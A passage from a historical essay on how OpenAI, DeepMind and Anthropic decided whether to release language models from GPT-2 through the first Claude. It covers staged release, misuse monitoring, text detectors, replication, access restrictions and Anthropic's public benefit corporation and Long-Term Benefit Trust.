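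OpenAI said that this small increase made it more inclined to release the full model. But a survey of 200 people per model can easily miss a small difference, and Kreps and McCain expected the gap to become significant with more respondents. The average may also be the wrong measure, because somebody using the model can throw away bad articles and publish the best. Nineteen readers gave the full model's story top marks on all three questions, compared with 14 for the 774-million-parameter model, though that difference could also be chance.

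The survey had other weaknesses. It used a single news event, and Kreps and McCain tested the models one after another, so the three groups of readers may have differed. The published scores don't include a real article for comparison. Other researchers had found that Mechanical Turk workers did no better than chance at telling machine text from human text, while students who had first gone through some examples did much better. Rating a story as credible also doesn't show that it changed the reader's mind.

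In written comments, one reader noticed that a story had the United States and North Korea fighting two long nuclear wars, but many others explained inaccuracies away because the story seemed plausible. Several suspected fake news, but none indicated that they thought a machine had written the story they read.

### Extremist text and detectors

Alex Newhouse, Jason Blazakis and Kris McGuffie of the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied whether extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to produce propaganda. They fine-tuned separate models on manifestos by white-supremacist attackers, translated speeches by the leader of Islamic State, anarchist writings and Marxist-Leninist texts. They then prompted each model with a phrase about the greatest danger facing the world and generated about 50 long outputs from it.

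They measured which words were distinctive of each model's output and used software to sort the outputs by topic. The four ideologies separated fairly cleanly, with some lapses. For example, the white-supremacist model produced a passage attacking Christianity, apparently because one of the manifestos had set out such arguments to refute them.

Newhouse and his co-authors showed that a small group needed little more than a collection of texts to fine-tune GPT-2 to generate propaganda. They hadn't yet tested whether anyone found the propaganda persuasive, and its vocabulary is weak evidence of that. They also compared ideologies rather than sizes of GPT-2, so their results didn't show how much danger the next release would add. This kind of fine-tuning requires a copy of the model, and OpenAI released the full model to the public in the same post where it reported these findings.

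Reliable detectors of machine-written text would have made this less worrying. In May OpenAI published a simple detector based on which words and pairs of words a text contained. Guessing would be right half the time, and the detector was right 88% of the time for text from the smallest GPT-2 model and 74% for text from the largest. Its accuracy rose to 97% and 93% when GPT-2 chose each word from only the 40 most likely, because this made the text more predictable.

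By November OpenAI had a better detector, which recognised the full model's output with about 95% accuracy. The test used 5,000 web texts and 5,000 GPT-2 outputs, each roughly 350 words long. Accuracy passed 90% at about 70 words, so short social media posts would be harder to classify. A detector's accuracy could fall to about 50%, no better than chance, if it had learned from text that GPT-2 produced with one method of choosing words and an adversary used another.

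Even a detector that is 95% accurate can flag more human posts than machine ones. Suppose a website receives a million posts, 10,000 of them written by a machine, and the detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It would catch 9,500 machine posts but also flag 49,500 of the 990,000 human ones, so 84% of the flagged posts would be human. At 99.9% accuracy, it would catch 9,990 machine posts and flag 990 human ones, so only 9% of the flagged posts would be human. This is why OpenAI said in August that a working detector would probably need to be between 99.9% and 99.99% accurate.

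The Middlebury group found that a detector called GROVER missed most of the text from their fine-tuned models but almost never flagged human writing as machine-generated. So if it flags one or two posts in every hundred from a network of accounts, investigators have good reason to suspect that the network uses a language model. This helps them catch large campaigns but is little help to someone reading a single article. The finding also came from a small sample.

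### The search for misuse

OpenAI watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. Some people there discussed misusing GPT-2, but they showed little technical understanding, and the discussions had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the early interest to media coverage of the announcement. In November OpenAI still had no strong evidence of misuse.

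This is reassuring about bored forum users and people who make spam tools, whose conversations are fairly easy to find. It is much weaker evidence about governments and other skilled groups, which don't plan campaigns on public forums. OpenAI acknowledged this and said it couldn't devote significant resources to fighting such groups. It also kept its monitoring methods secret so that its targets wouldn't move elsewhere. That is sensible, but it prevents outsiders from checking how thoroughly OpenAI looked.

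Before August, the public had only the two smallest models, so a lack of misuse may have meant that they weren't good enough to be worth misusing. The 774-million-parameter model was available for less than three months before the full release, and a criminal group would have needed some of that time to build a product around it. Any success the group had would also have been difficult to recognise, because the detectors worked poorly on fine-tuned models.

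### What could have stopped the next release

OpenAI withheld GPT-2 because the model could write convincing text in large quantities. It also commissioned tests, which neither DeepMind's contract nor the stop-and-assist clause had provided for. But it set no threshold at which a test result would require it to act.

In practice, model size and elapsed time determined what OpenAI released. Size was a reasonable proxy for capability because OpenAI had trained all four models on the same data in the same way. It works less well for comparing models from different laboratories. GROVER, which the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had built to write and detect fake news, produced believable articles more reliably than GPT-2 because of its training data. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that it was unclear how to compare two such models' potential for misuse.

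In May OpenAI listed seven factors behind its decision on the 355-million-parameter model, including how easily people could use it, how soon others might replicate it and how much demand there was for beneficial uses. It didn't say how much weight each factor had or what combination would have made it wait. In August it said it planned to release the full model in a few months, but that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model, "could change this". This was the closest OpenAI came in the nine months to stating a condition for stopping. But it didn't say how serious the findings or misuse would have to be, and "could" left it free to go ahead anyway.

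OpenAI published one demanding target, 99.9% accuracy for a detector. Three months later, its best detector reached 95%. OpenAI said this was too low for a detector to work alone, and released the model. It had never made the target a condition of release, so it broke no promise, but a bad result on the main technical defence evidently wasn't enough to delay the last stage.

Reassuring results also affected OpenAI's release decisions more than worrying ones did. In August OpenAI said it had become more cautious about releasing language models after finding that people believed GPT-2's articles. This caution changed the tone of the announcement, but OpenAI still released a version of the model at the same time. In November it was more willing to release the full model because it had found the model's articles barely more believable than the previous version's.

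A threshold wouldn't have required much more science. OpenAI could have announced that it would withhold any model scoring above 6.5 in the Cornell survey. The 355-million-parameter model scored below that and the two larger ones above it, though the scores date from October, after the 774-million-parameter model's release. The number would have been arbitrary, because nobody knew what score was dangerous, but OpenAI would have had to explain publicly why it was changing or ignoring its limit. OpenAI had no risk levels for GPT-2, but it later adopted them, and in February 2026 Fortune (2026) reported that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "high" level for cybersecurity.

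Each stage was also irreversible because OpenAI released the model itself. If spammers had started using the 774-million-parameter model in September, OpenAI could have withheld the full version, but it couldn't have recalled the copies people had already downloaded.

### What the critics said

Some researchers considered the announcement a publicity stunt. IEEE Spectrum reported suspicions that OpenAI had deliberately exaggerated GPT-2's power, and quoted the machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton, who found the technology "unremarkable" given all the attention. According to The Next Web, OpenAI had briefed selected journalists in advance under embargo. The practice is common, but it produced a burst of stories on the same day about an AI too dangerous to release. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called such a headline overwrought.

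OpenAI's safety concern and its wish for publicity were probably both real. Its own wording was much milder than the headlines, and a company that only wanted attention had it by the end of February, without needing to spend nine months negotiating with universities and testing detectors. But the attention was useful to OpenAI, which ended the announcement by inviting readers to apply for jobs. The publicity may have done a little harm, if Solaiman and colleagues were right that media attention got forum users talking about misuse.

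Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher and an editor of the online magazine The Gradient, made a more substantial case in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). He argued that AI had advanced quickly because researchers could download, check and build on each other's work, and that if a laboratory as influential as OpenAI stopped sharing, others might follow.

His fear about OpenAI proved right, though withholding GPT-2 did little lasting damage in itself, since anyone could download the full model by November. OpenAI offered its successor, GPT-3, only through an interface. In April 2025, Fortune (2025) described a planned open model as OpenAI's first since GPT-2. Two months earlier, Altman had said he thought OpenAI had been on the "wrong side of history" over releasing its models (Willison, 2025). It is unclear how much GPT-2 contributed to OpenAI's move away from open models.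 One reason OpenAI gave for the interface, quoted by Tech Policy Press, was that a company can't adjust access to an open model after it turns out to be harmful, as the staged release had just demonstrated. An interface also lets a company charge for every use.

Zhang also thought OpenAI had exaggerated the threat. He distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. Knowing about a bomb doesn't protect anybody from it, but people who know about Photoshop are much less likely to believe a doctored photograph. He therefore argued that the best defence against a text generator would be to make its power widely known. He added that OpenAI's showcase story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes was incoherent because the animals had one horn in one sentence and four in the next.

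The objection about quality became somewhat weaker when Zhang added a correction saying he had linked to the wrong set of unselected samples. The right ones were much closer in quality to the story that OpenAI had picked. The Cornell readers also seemed willing to overlook mistakes of this kind. Zhang's argument about awareness is better, but it supports part of what OpenAI did. In 2019 most people didn't know that a machine could write a news article, and they learned it faster from the sensational headlines than they would have from a technical paper. Awareness is also a poor defence against spam, which can fill a forum with junk even if every reader knows where it comes from.

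With hindsight, GPT-2 seems to have been much less dangerous than the headlines suggested. OpenAI's tentative wording was more accurate. It said the model might be misused, which was reasonable to investigate, and nine months later it reported that it had found little misuse. The evidence doesn't establish that withholding the model prevented any harm.

Zhang was willing to accept a short delay if OpenAI committed to a release date. A fixed date would have been fairer to researchers waiting for the model, but it is nearly the opposite of a capability gate, because the model would come out on that date whatever the test results. OpenAI never set a date, though its staged release worked in much the same way.

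### The replication

In August 2019, shortly after OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter model, a group at Brown University published its own version of the full model. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reported in *OpenGPT-2* that two master's students with no experience in language modelling had done much of the work. The group adapted GROVER's code and, like OpenAI, collected web pages through Reddit links. Google provided the computing power for free, which would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices. The model scored about as well as GPT-2 on most of the standard datasets they tested.

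They argued that OpenAI's strategy depended on GPT-2 being hard to copy, which it wasn't, and that defenders needed large models to detect machine text. OpenAI's detector research partly supports them, since detectors trained on the larger models' output were more accurate and robust. They also said they had tried several times to reach GPT-2's creators with technical questions, without success, even though OpenAI wanted researchers to coordinate.

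The replication greatly weakened the case for waiting until November, but it doesn't show that the delay had been worthless until then. For six months, a spammer who wanted a model of this quality needed some competence and either $50,000 or someone willing to cover the cost. OpenAI said in August that it had talked to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, yet no model of that size was public, so several laboratories had held back, whether out of caution or for commercial reasons. Hugging Face and GROVER's developers had also openly withheld large models.

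But such restraint fails as soon as one group publishes. If six groups can build a model and each has an independent 10% chance of releasing it, the chance that at least one will is 47%. With twenty groups, it is 88%. The number of capable groups grows as computing becomes cheaper, so a laboratory acting alone can usually delay a technology's release but can't prevent it.

### Practice for more dangerous models

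OpenAI's main answer to its critics was that the staged release was justified even if GPT-2 wasn't very dangerous. In February it wrote that AI researchers would eventually have to decide what to publish, as biologists and computer security experts already did, and that it hoped to provide a case study. Although other organisations had released larger models by November, OpenAI said it had kept to its plan so that developers of powerful models could learn from a complete staged release.

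By then the delay protected almost nobody, which makes it more believable that OpenAI wanted the practice. It also means that the practice left out the most important step, which is refusing a release when staff, investors and competitors are waiting for one. OpenAI learned how to write a model-sharing agreement, work with outside researchers and watch for misuse. But it continued the plan for the sake of completing it, so it never had to refuse a release and didn't learn how.

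Practising on a weak model also has a drawback. People who heard in 2019 that a text generator was too dangerous to release, and then saw no harm follow, had some reason to discount the next warning. OpenAI could reply that it had called the release an experiment from the start, but many people would have seen only the headlines.

Other researchers took up the idea of staged release. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the small first release as an attempt to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. It recommends that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets early access. A company that chooses its own testers, as OpenAI did for GPT-2, can drop those who publish unflattering results, and testers who know this may keep quiet.

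Staged release also requires a developer to keep control of its model between stages. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts how Stability AI tried a similar approach in 2022 with its image generator Stable Diffusion. The company first let people use the model on its own servers, but the model leaked 12 days later. In 2023 some researchers still recommended staged release, but there was no standard for how long the stages should last.

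The staged release was therefore moderately useful for learning about sharing models, but much less useful as preparation for a rule that might forbid release. It also gave OpenAI experience of how little it could learn from its tests, which a contract or charter couldn't provide. A developer that later wanted to write a threshold into a policy would at least know that reader surveys and forum monitoring were not enough.

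### Where the authors went

Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, three of the seven people who wrote the February announcement, later co-founded Anthropic. Clark also co-wrote the 2019 release report, whose other authors included Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Irene Solaiman. Askell moved to Anthropic, where she worked on the character and values of its Claude models. Brundage led policy research at OpenAI and left in 2024. Solaiman, who contributed most to the report, joined Hugging Face, which distributes open models.

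This overlap is weak evidence of where the scaling policies came from. OpenAI had a small policy staff in 2019, and people who write about the misuse of AI are likely to work on similar questions afterwards, whatever they learned from GPT-2. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, so some of them were bound to have worked on its best-known model. They could also have drawn opposite lessons from it, since one person might remember that a laboratory can hold back a model and survive the criticism, and another that two students undid the decision in six months.

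## Release decisions from GPT-3 to the first Claude, 2020 to 2022

OpenAI could not recall GPT-2 once people had downloaded it. It avoided this problem with GPT-3 by keeping the model on its own servers. Over the next two and a half years, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic each restricted their strongest language models, and each could cite safety as a reason. But companies also restrict models to charge for them or hide them from competitors. A plan that changed because a test revealed a dangerous ability, or a restriction that a company kept even though it lost money by doing so, would be better evidence of the founders' beliefs.

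### GPT-3 as a service

On 11 June 2020, OpenAI (2020) opened a private beta of an API, an interface for sending text to a model and getting text back. Customers could adapt GPT-3 by showing it examples but never received the model itself. Early users included Reddit, the study-app company Quizlet and the Middlebury Institute, whose researchers had tested GPT-2 on extremist propaganda. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) noted the contrast with OpenAI's handling of GPT-2.

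OpenAI gave three reasons for offering GPT-3 through an interface instead of publishing the model. The first was that selling access would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. The second was that few organisations could afford to run such large models, so an interface would let smaller businesses use them. The third was that OpenAI could cut off people who misused the model.

The second reason explains why OpenAI built an interface, but not why it withheld the model, since it could have released the model as well. The other two reasons, making money and limiting misuse, both favour offering access only through the interface.

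OpenAI reviewed every application before it could go live. Reviewers asked who would use it, how risky it was and how the developer would deal with misuse. They were most wary of open-ended applications, which let people generate large amounts of text from any prompt. A developer could make an application safer by, for example, having a person check its output or limiting the application to one topic.

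These rules depended on the use, so OpenAI could approve GPT-3 for summarising documents and refuse it for an unrestricted text generator. This approach is sensible for spam, where the harm depends mostly on the user's purpose. It wasn't a capability gate, because no test result would have led OpenAI to keep GPT-3 from everybody. In a later comment to a US government agency, OpenAI said that GPT-3 was much more capable than any earlier language model, which again raised the question of how to release it. Capability seems to have made OpenAI more careful in a general way.

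In September 2020 OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products. By then tens of thousands of people had applied to OpenAI's academic access programme, which was starting with very few of them. Microsoft's investment in OpenAI explains its special treatment better than safety does, because a cautious developer willing to make an exception for a trusted partner could also have made one for some university researchers.

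### What OpenAI learned from misuse

OpenAI learned much more about misuse from almost two years of selling access to GPT-3 than it had from watching forums in 2019. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reported that the company had stopped hundreds of people and groups from misusing the model. OpenAI had prepared mainly for political disinformation but also found spam for dubious medical products and users role-playing racist fantasies.

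OpenAI limited the length of GPT-3's output because earlier propaganda campaigns had relied on people writing long, misleading articles. It then ran a pilot study of longer text and found that the limits had little effect on how often users broke its rules. It came to believe that short posts promoting misleading content might be the greater risk.

OpenAI did change its mind because of evidence, but the evidence was about how people behaved, and it weakened the case for a restriction. It also supports Hassabis's distrust of thresholds set in advance. If OpenAI had set a threshold in 2020, it would probably have based it on the ability to write believable news articles, which its partners had studied in GPT-2. A model could have stayed below that threshold and still been excellent at writing ads for fake medicine.

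A developer needs to test a model before release for dangers such as helping someone make a biological weapon, even if the test is crude, because misuse is a bad way to discover them. Learning from misuse is reasonable for spam, since a company can close the account and improve its filters.

By March 2022 OpenAI had ended the waiting list for GPT-3, saying it had become more confident in its ability to detect and respond to misuse. This reasoning is fairly close to the later idea that better safeguards should permit wider access. But OpenAI hadn't said beforehand how good its detection had to be, and each new customer also brought in revenue.

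### Codex and DALL-E 2

OpenAI came closer to testing for a dangerous capability with Codex, a descendant of GPT-3 trained on public computer code. Its July 2021 paper on Codex included an analysis of hazards such as insecure code, effects on jobs and users trusting the model too much. The researchers also considered whether Codex would help people write malicious software. They judged that the current model didn't make this materially easier, but they wanted to keep studying the question as models improved.

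The analysis therefore assessed a named capability against a rough threshold, "materially", but OpenAI didn't commit to act on the result. It could still have sold Codex if the researchers had found that the model made malware much easier to write. In the paper's test of general programming ability, Codex solved about 29% of 164 short problems on its first attempt, whereas GPT-3 solved none. OpenAI attached no restriction to that score either.

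The finding probably didn't determine whether OpenAI released Codex. GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, had begun offering selected programmers an assistant based on Codex about a week before the paper appeared. OpenAI's researchers may have finished their analysis earlier, but outsiders couldn't object to it until people were already using the model.

OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions, in April 2022, and again started with a small group and a waiting list. It had removed many violent and sexual images from the training data, and it tried to prevent users from making realistic pictures of real people's faces. These precautions addressed specific things the model could do, so capability did affect the terms of access.

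OpenAI dropped the waiting list for DALL-E 2 on 28 September 2022, saying that experience with early users had helped it improve its safety systems. Five weeks earlier, Stability AI had published Stable Diffusion, which people could run on their own computers. This competition gave OpenAI an obvious commercial reason to stop making customers wait. It also weakened the safety reason for holding back, because someone who wanted a fake photograph could now use Stable Diffusion instead. Since both effects came from the same competition, we can't tell from the date which mattered more to OpenAI.

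### The joint principles of June 2022

On 2 June 2022, OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs, which all sold language models, jointly published *Best practices for deploying language models*. The companies asked developers to prohibit misuse, reduce unintentional harm and work with the people their models affect. They suggested usage rules, content filters, limits on how fast customers could generate text, and approval of applications before launch. They also asked developers to evaluate their models thoroughly and document known weaknesses.

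These recommendations apply equally to weak and strong models. They include testing, but no test result would require a developer to delay a release or stop training. The three companies were writing for firms that had already decided to sell a model, and their advice largely described what OpenAI was doing with GPT-3.

Google, Microsoft and Anthropic issued statements of support. Neither Cohere nor AI21 Labs had grown out of fears about AGI, so the agreement is evidence that ordinary concerns about spam, bias and reputation were enough to produce this kind of policy. Anthropic expressed the most worry of the three supporting companies, writing that language models had "significant inherent safety issues which need to be worked on". At the time it had trained Claude but wasn't selling anything.

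### DeepMind's unreleased models

DeepMind was more restrictive than OpenAI and didn't release its language model Gopher or its chatbot Sparrow to the public. It described Gopher in December 2021. The model had 280 billion parameters, about 60% more than GPT-3. DeepMind published the results together with a survey of 21 risks from language models, including misinformation, private data leaks and discrimination. In September 2022 it described Sparrow, which looked up evidence for its answers and was trained to follow a set of rules. Sparrow broke the rules 8% of the time when people tried to trick it into doing so.

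DeepMind did not announce a simple threshold for releasing Sparrow, such as the figure falling below 1%. Gopher's risk survey listed possible harms, and there is no sign that a particular test result kept the model private.

DeepMind also gave up much less by holding back releases than a start-up would have. Its income came mainly from other Alphabet companies, and it had no language product that needed customers. Google was similarly slow to release its own chatbot, LaMDA, although its founders had no reputation for worrying about extinction. Google had a brand to protect and a search business that a good chatbot might damage. DeepMind did publish the code for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, in 2021, but its choice of what to share is consistent with safety, scientific prestige and Google's interests.

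### How Anthropic held back Claude

Anthropic had more to gain from a release than DeepMind did. According to its *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of deploying it publicly. Anthropic generally did not publish its work on capabilities because it didn't want to speed up AI progress, and it tried to be careful about demonstrating new abilities.

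Billy Perrigo interviewed Dario Amodei for the TIME profile *Inside Anthropic* two years after Amodei decided to hold back the company's new chatbot. According to Perrigo, the chatbot was far more powerful than anything Amodei had seen, and its makers were in awe of it. Anthropic had about 50 employees, and a release could have made it famous. Amodei chose to continue internal safety testing because he worried about what a release might set off, particularly a race to build larger and perhaps more dangerous systems. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later.

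Amodei said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* in 2025 that the delay lasted roughly six months. He said the technology was so new that Anthropic wasn't sure of its safety properties, and that the company didn't want to start a race.

These dates are consistent if Anthropic finished training the model before it was ready for release. Three months before ChatGPT's launch was the end of August 2022, and six and a half months after that was mid-March 2023. NDTV also gives March 2023 as Claude's launch date. Anthropic would then have had a trained model in spring 2022 and one it could have released by late summer, and the public release would have come nine months to a year after training ended.

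The restriction applied only to release, and Anthropic kept developing Claude. It argued that safety researchers needed large models because some dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability, and some safety methods didn't work on small models. *Gods and Demons*, a chapter in Karen Hao's history of OpenAI, describes Amodei as favoring accelerating AI development while holding back its adoption. A rule meant to prevent a dangerous model from being built would have had to apply well before release.

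Amodei compared his choice to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both stay silent. Anthropic held Claude back and OpenAI launched, which put Anthropic in the position of the prisoner who stays silent and is betrayed, the worst outcome for either player. The comparison makes Anthropic's strategy look a little better than it was, because cooperation usually requires the players to know what the others are doing, and Anthropic doesn't seem to have announced its restraint until March 2023. Without knowing about that restraint, OpenAI could hardly reciprocate it. Some people in AI safety circles have speculated that OpenAI's staff had heard about Claude. If so, the news may even have made them hurry.

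Amodei told Perrigo that he suspected the decision was "the right thing to do", but that it was "not totally clear-cut".

### Other reasons to wait

Anthropic may have had no product to launch. Amodei told Fortune that its founders began with no idea how or when they would make money. In the transcript in InfoCaptor's *Anthropic Co-founder*, Tom Brown, another co-founder, says they didn't know whether they would make a product at all. In a conversation among the co-founders that Anthropic published, one of them recalls arguing for a non-profit that would only do safety research. The founders might therefore have left a good chatbot on the company's internal messaging system without feeling that they were giving anything up.

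Anthropic may also have lacked the computers to serve the public. Summify's *Anthropic Co-founder* (2025), an automatic summary of Brown's interview, says Anthropic built a version of Claude for the messaging service Slack in mid-2022 but delayed its release because it was uncertain how Claude would affect society and its infrastructure wasn't ready. A machine-written summary is poor evidence of exactly what Brown meant, but the explanation is plausible for a company with 50 employees. Anthropic probably could not have served the million users that ChatGPT gained in five days.

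Weak infrastructure doesn't explain why Anthropic didn't run even a small beta, however. OpenAI had already started with a few approved customers, and serving twenty companies would not have taken many computers. The wish to avoid a race is a better explanation, because competitors would have learned how good Claude was even from a small beta. A lack of interest in products explains the decision just as well as the wish to avoid a race.

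Cost is a weaker explanation for Anthropic's decision to wait. After its 2022 funding round, the company had enough money either to run a beta or to wait. Waiting would have been much harder for a company with only a few months of money left.

Restraint also had some commercial benefit. Perrigo reports that many people in AI safety saw the decision as proof that Anthropic put safety ahead of money, and Hao writes that the company made use of the contrast with OpenAI. A reputation for caution can help attract researchers who worry about AI, and later perhaps customers who worry about scandals. But gaining that reputation seems an unlikely reason to withhold a product, especially since Anthropic didn't tell the public for months.

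Amodei has since called the decision "very commercially expensive", according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026). Perrigo puts the likely cost in the billions. The cost Amodei expected in August 2022 is better evidence of his conviction, and it was probably much smaller, because hardly anyone, even at OpenAI, foresaw how popular ChatGPT would be.

All these accounts also date from after ChatGPT's release, when Anthropic had a reason to present the delay as a sacrifice. Minutes or emails from August 2022 would be much more convincing. Still, the company gave the main outline in March 2023, before it became one of OpenAI's leading competitors, and its later accounts broadly match that one.

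### Where safety and profit predict different decisions

The table compares four choices for which the two motives lead to at least somewhat different predictions.

| Choice | If safety mattered most | If profit mattered most | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who else may have GPT-3 | Nobody, or a few careful researchers | A large investor | OpenAI licensed it to Microsoft |
| Which GPT-3 applications to approve | Refuse risky ones, even from good customers | Refuse those likely to cause an expensive scandal | OpenAI reviewed them all and was wary of open-ended ones |
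| Whether to offer DALL-E 2 to everyone | Wait for better filters, or until a similar model is public | Open it when competitors appear | OpenAI opened it after improving its filters and after Stable Diffusion came out |
| Whether to offer Claude to a few customers in 2022 | Refuse, if a beta might start a race | Accept, to begin earning money | Anthropic kept it internal |

Profit is the likelier motive for the licence and safety for the decision about Claude, while the motives for the other two choices are unclear. OpenAI's reviews slowed its sales, so short-term revenue was not its only concern, but they could also have served long-term profit by keeping spammers and racists from damaging the product's reputation.

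Safety research can also be profitable. OpenAI developed InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that was better at following users' intentions, as part of its work on long-term safety, and customers overwhelmingly preferred it to the original. To reduce spam, OpenAI also limited how fast people could generate text, which helped customers control their spending. OpenAI expected safety and profit to conflict at times, since more powerful systems would often take longer to evaluate and companies would lose sales while they waited.

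The length of a delay doesn't reliably show how committed a lab was to safety. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and, according to its *GPT-4 System Card*, tested and adjusted it from then on. It released GPT-4 in March 2023, so it held back its best model for about as long as Anthropic held back a Claude that was ready for release. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI launched a chatbot, ChatGPT, in the meantime.

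### The condition for releasing Claude

Anthropic explained in *Core views* that it had begun to deploy Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. The decision therefore depended on Claude's capability relative to its competitors'.

Suppose models are scored for capability from 0 to 100, and in August 2022 Claude scored 60 and the best public model 40. ChatGPT then raises the public level to 55. Claude's lead shrinks from 20 points to 5, so Anthropic releases it. A capability gate set at 50 would still require Anthropic to have safeguards in place, whatever its competitors had done.

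Anthropic's reasoning makes sense if the main danger is a race, because a model that barely exceeds what people already have is unlikely to start one. It also makes sense if the danger is misuse and models that are already public are just as useful to criminals. But two companies that both follow this rule can keep overtaking each other in small steps, without either taking a step large enough for the rule to prevent. The staged release of GPT-2 carried the same risk.

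In the same document, Anthropic said it planned to make public commitments to develop models "beyond a certain capability threshold" only if it could meet safety standards. It also planned to let an independent organisation evaluate its models' capabilities and safety. It wrote this on 8 March 2023, three months after ChatGPT appeared and six months before it published the first scaling policy.

The idea was a little older than the document. In the co-founders' conversation, one of them says he first discussed it with Paul Christiano in late 2022. They initially thought about capping the size of models until researchers had solved certain safety problems. A single cap that somebody would later have to lift seemed strange, so they considered a series of thresholds, with tests at each one and stricter safety and security measures as models passed them.

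"Late 2022" could mean just before or just after ChatGPT's release, but both are before governments began asking companies for such policies in 2023. The recollection comes from an interested party speaking after the policy had become a source of pride, though Christiano could have contradicted it. The co-founder's account of the idea's origin doesn't mention Claude, which Anthropic had built but not yet released in late 2022.

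## Anthropic's incorporation as a public benefit corporation

Anthropic became a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2021, so its directors had explicit legal permission to accept the lost sales when Dario Amodei withheld Claude from release in 2022. The founders had also planned a committee that would eventually elect some of the directors. Both commitments have legal force, which OpenAI's charter mostly lacks, but their strength depends on who can use them.

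### What Delaware law asks of directors

Section 362 of Delaware's corporation law requires a public benefit corporation to name at least one specific public benefit in its certificate of incorporation, the founding document filed with the state. Under section 365, the directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the benefit named in the certificate. Neither section specifies how much weight each should get, so a board that nearly always chose profit and one that often chose safety could both claim to have balanced them.

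A court is unlikely to decide which board was right. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, explains that judges apply the business judgment rule to such decisions. Under that rule, judges don't second-guess directors who acted with care and had no conflict of interest.

Under Section 367, only stockholders who together own at least 2% of the company's shares can sue to enforce the balancing duty. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. Someone harmed by a model might claim damages under other laws, but she can't ask a court to make the directors weigh her interests properly.

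PBC status therefore allows directors to delay a dangerous model but does not require them to do so at any set point. Anthropic conceded in 2023 that this status gave its board "legal latitude" but did not make directors accountable to the public. Some legal scholars think even the latitude adds little, because the business judgment rule already protects an ordinary company's directors when they consider other people's interests.

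Being a public benefit corporation (PBC) matters more when somebody offers to buy the company. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much more than Twitter's advisers thought the company was worth that, in Gadinis's view, the directors had to accept even if they distrusted him. A PBC's directors could have considered what he would do with the company. Anthropic's board could likewise refuse a bidder who planned to remove its models' safeguards, regardless of how capable the models were.

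Warby Parker, which sells glasses, and the insurer Lemonade are also PBCs, and their directors have the same balancing duty. PBC status doesn't specify a capability, threshold or test, and the duty to "balance" is too vague for anybody to check. Anthropic's choice of the form is weak evidence that its founders feared advanced AI and no evidence that they were thinking about capability gates.

### The purpose clause

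Anthropic could have made its certificate more specific than the statute. Section 362 includes reducing harm in its definition of public benefit, so the founders could have named preventing AI catastrophes as the company's purpose.

Anthropic's certificates of incorporation state its public benefit purpose in very broad terms. Willison (2026) compared the certificates, which the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman had obtained from Delaware. In the earliest, from 2021, Anthropic promises to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". All the later ones, up to 2024, replace that phrase with "the long term benefit of humanity".

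Almost any technology company could have used the 2021 wording, in which only "responsibly" hints at danger. Section 362 lists "cultural" and "technological" among the kinds of benefit a PBC may pursue, so a lawyer may have adapted the wording from that list.

A director could use the later wording to argue for delaying a model, because a few months of lost sales hardly matter over the long term, or for releasing it, because humanity's long-term future depends on a careful company staying ahead. Neither version mentions safety or anything a model might do.

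Anthropic had already included the phrase "long-term benefit" in the name of its planned committee in 2021, so the change was not a product of the 2023 surge.

### The Committee before 2023

Anthropic called the planned body the Long-Term Benefit Committee. The company says it used the time between the 2021 investment documents and the first election, due in 2023, to improve the legal structure, have experts look for weaknesses in it, and consider candidates. When ChatGPT appeared, Anthropic was incorporated as a PBC and had promised that the Committee would elect directors, but the Committee had not yet elected any.

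The promise required a sacrifice from both the investors, who would normally expect to elect directors in return for their money, and the founders, who accepted that people they didn't control would eventually choose some of the board. But Jaan Tallinn, who led the round, had worried about AI for years, so the founders probably didn't have to bargain hard. DeepMind's founders had to persuade a much less sympathetic buyer to agree to their ethics board.

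Like the nine-member board that DeepMind's leaders wanted, the Committee had powers that did not depend on AI reaching a certain level of capability. It was due to elect a director in 2023 whether or not Anthropic had built anything dangerous by then, and it would have had no vote in 2022 even if Claude had turned out to be catastrophic.

### The Trust and its special shares

Anthropic rebuilt the Committee as the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 and announced the change on 19 September, the day it published its scaling policy. The company had created a special class of stock, Class T, when it closed its third large funding round. Only the Trust holds this stock, which has almost no financial value but carries the right to elect and remove directors.

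The Trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two, and finally three, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who had helped to design the Trust as Anthropic's outside lawyers. It would gain its third seat on 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first, according to a condition quoted in a comment on a LessWrong copy of Stein-Perlman's post *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*.

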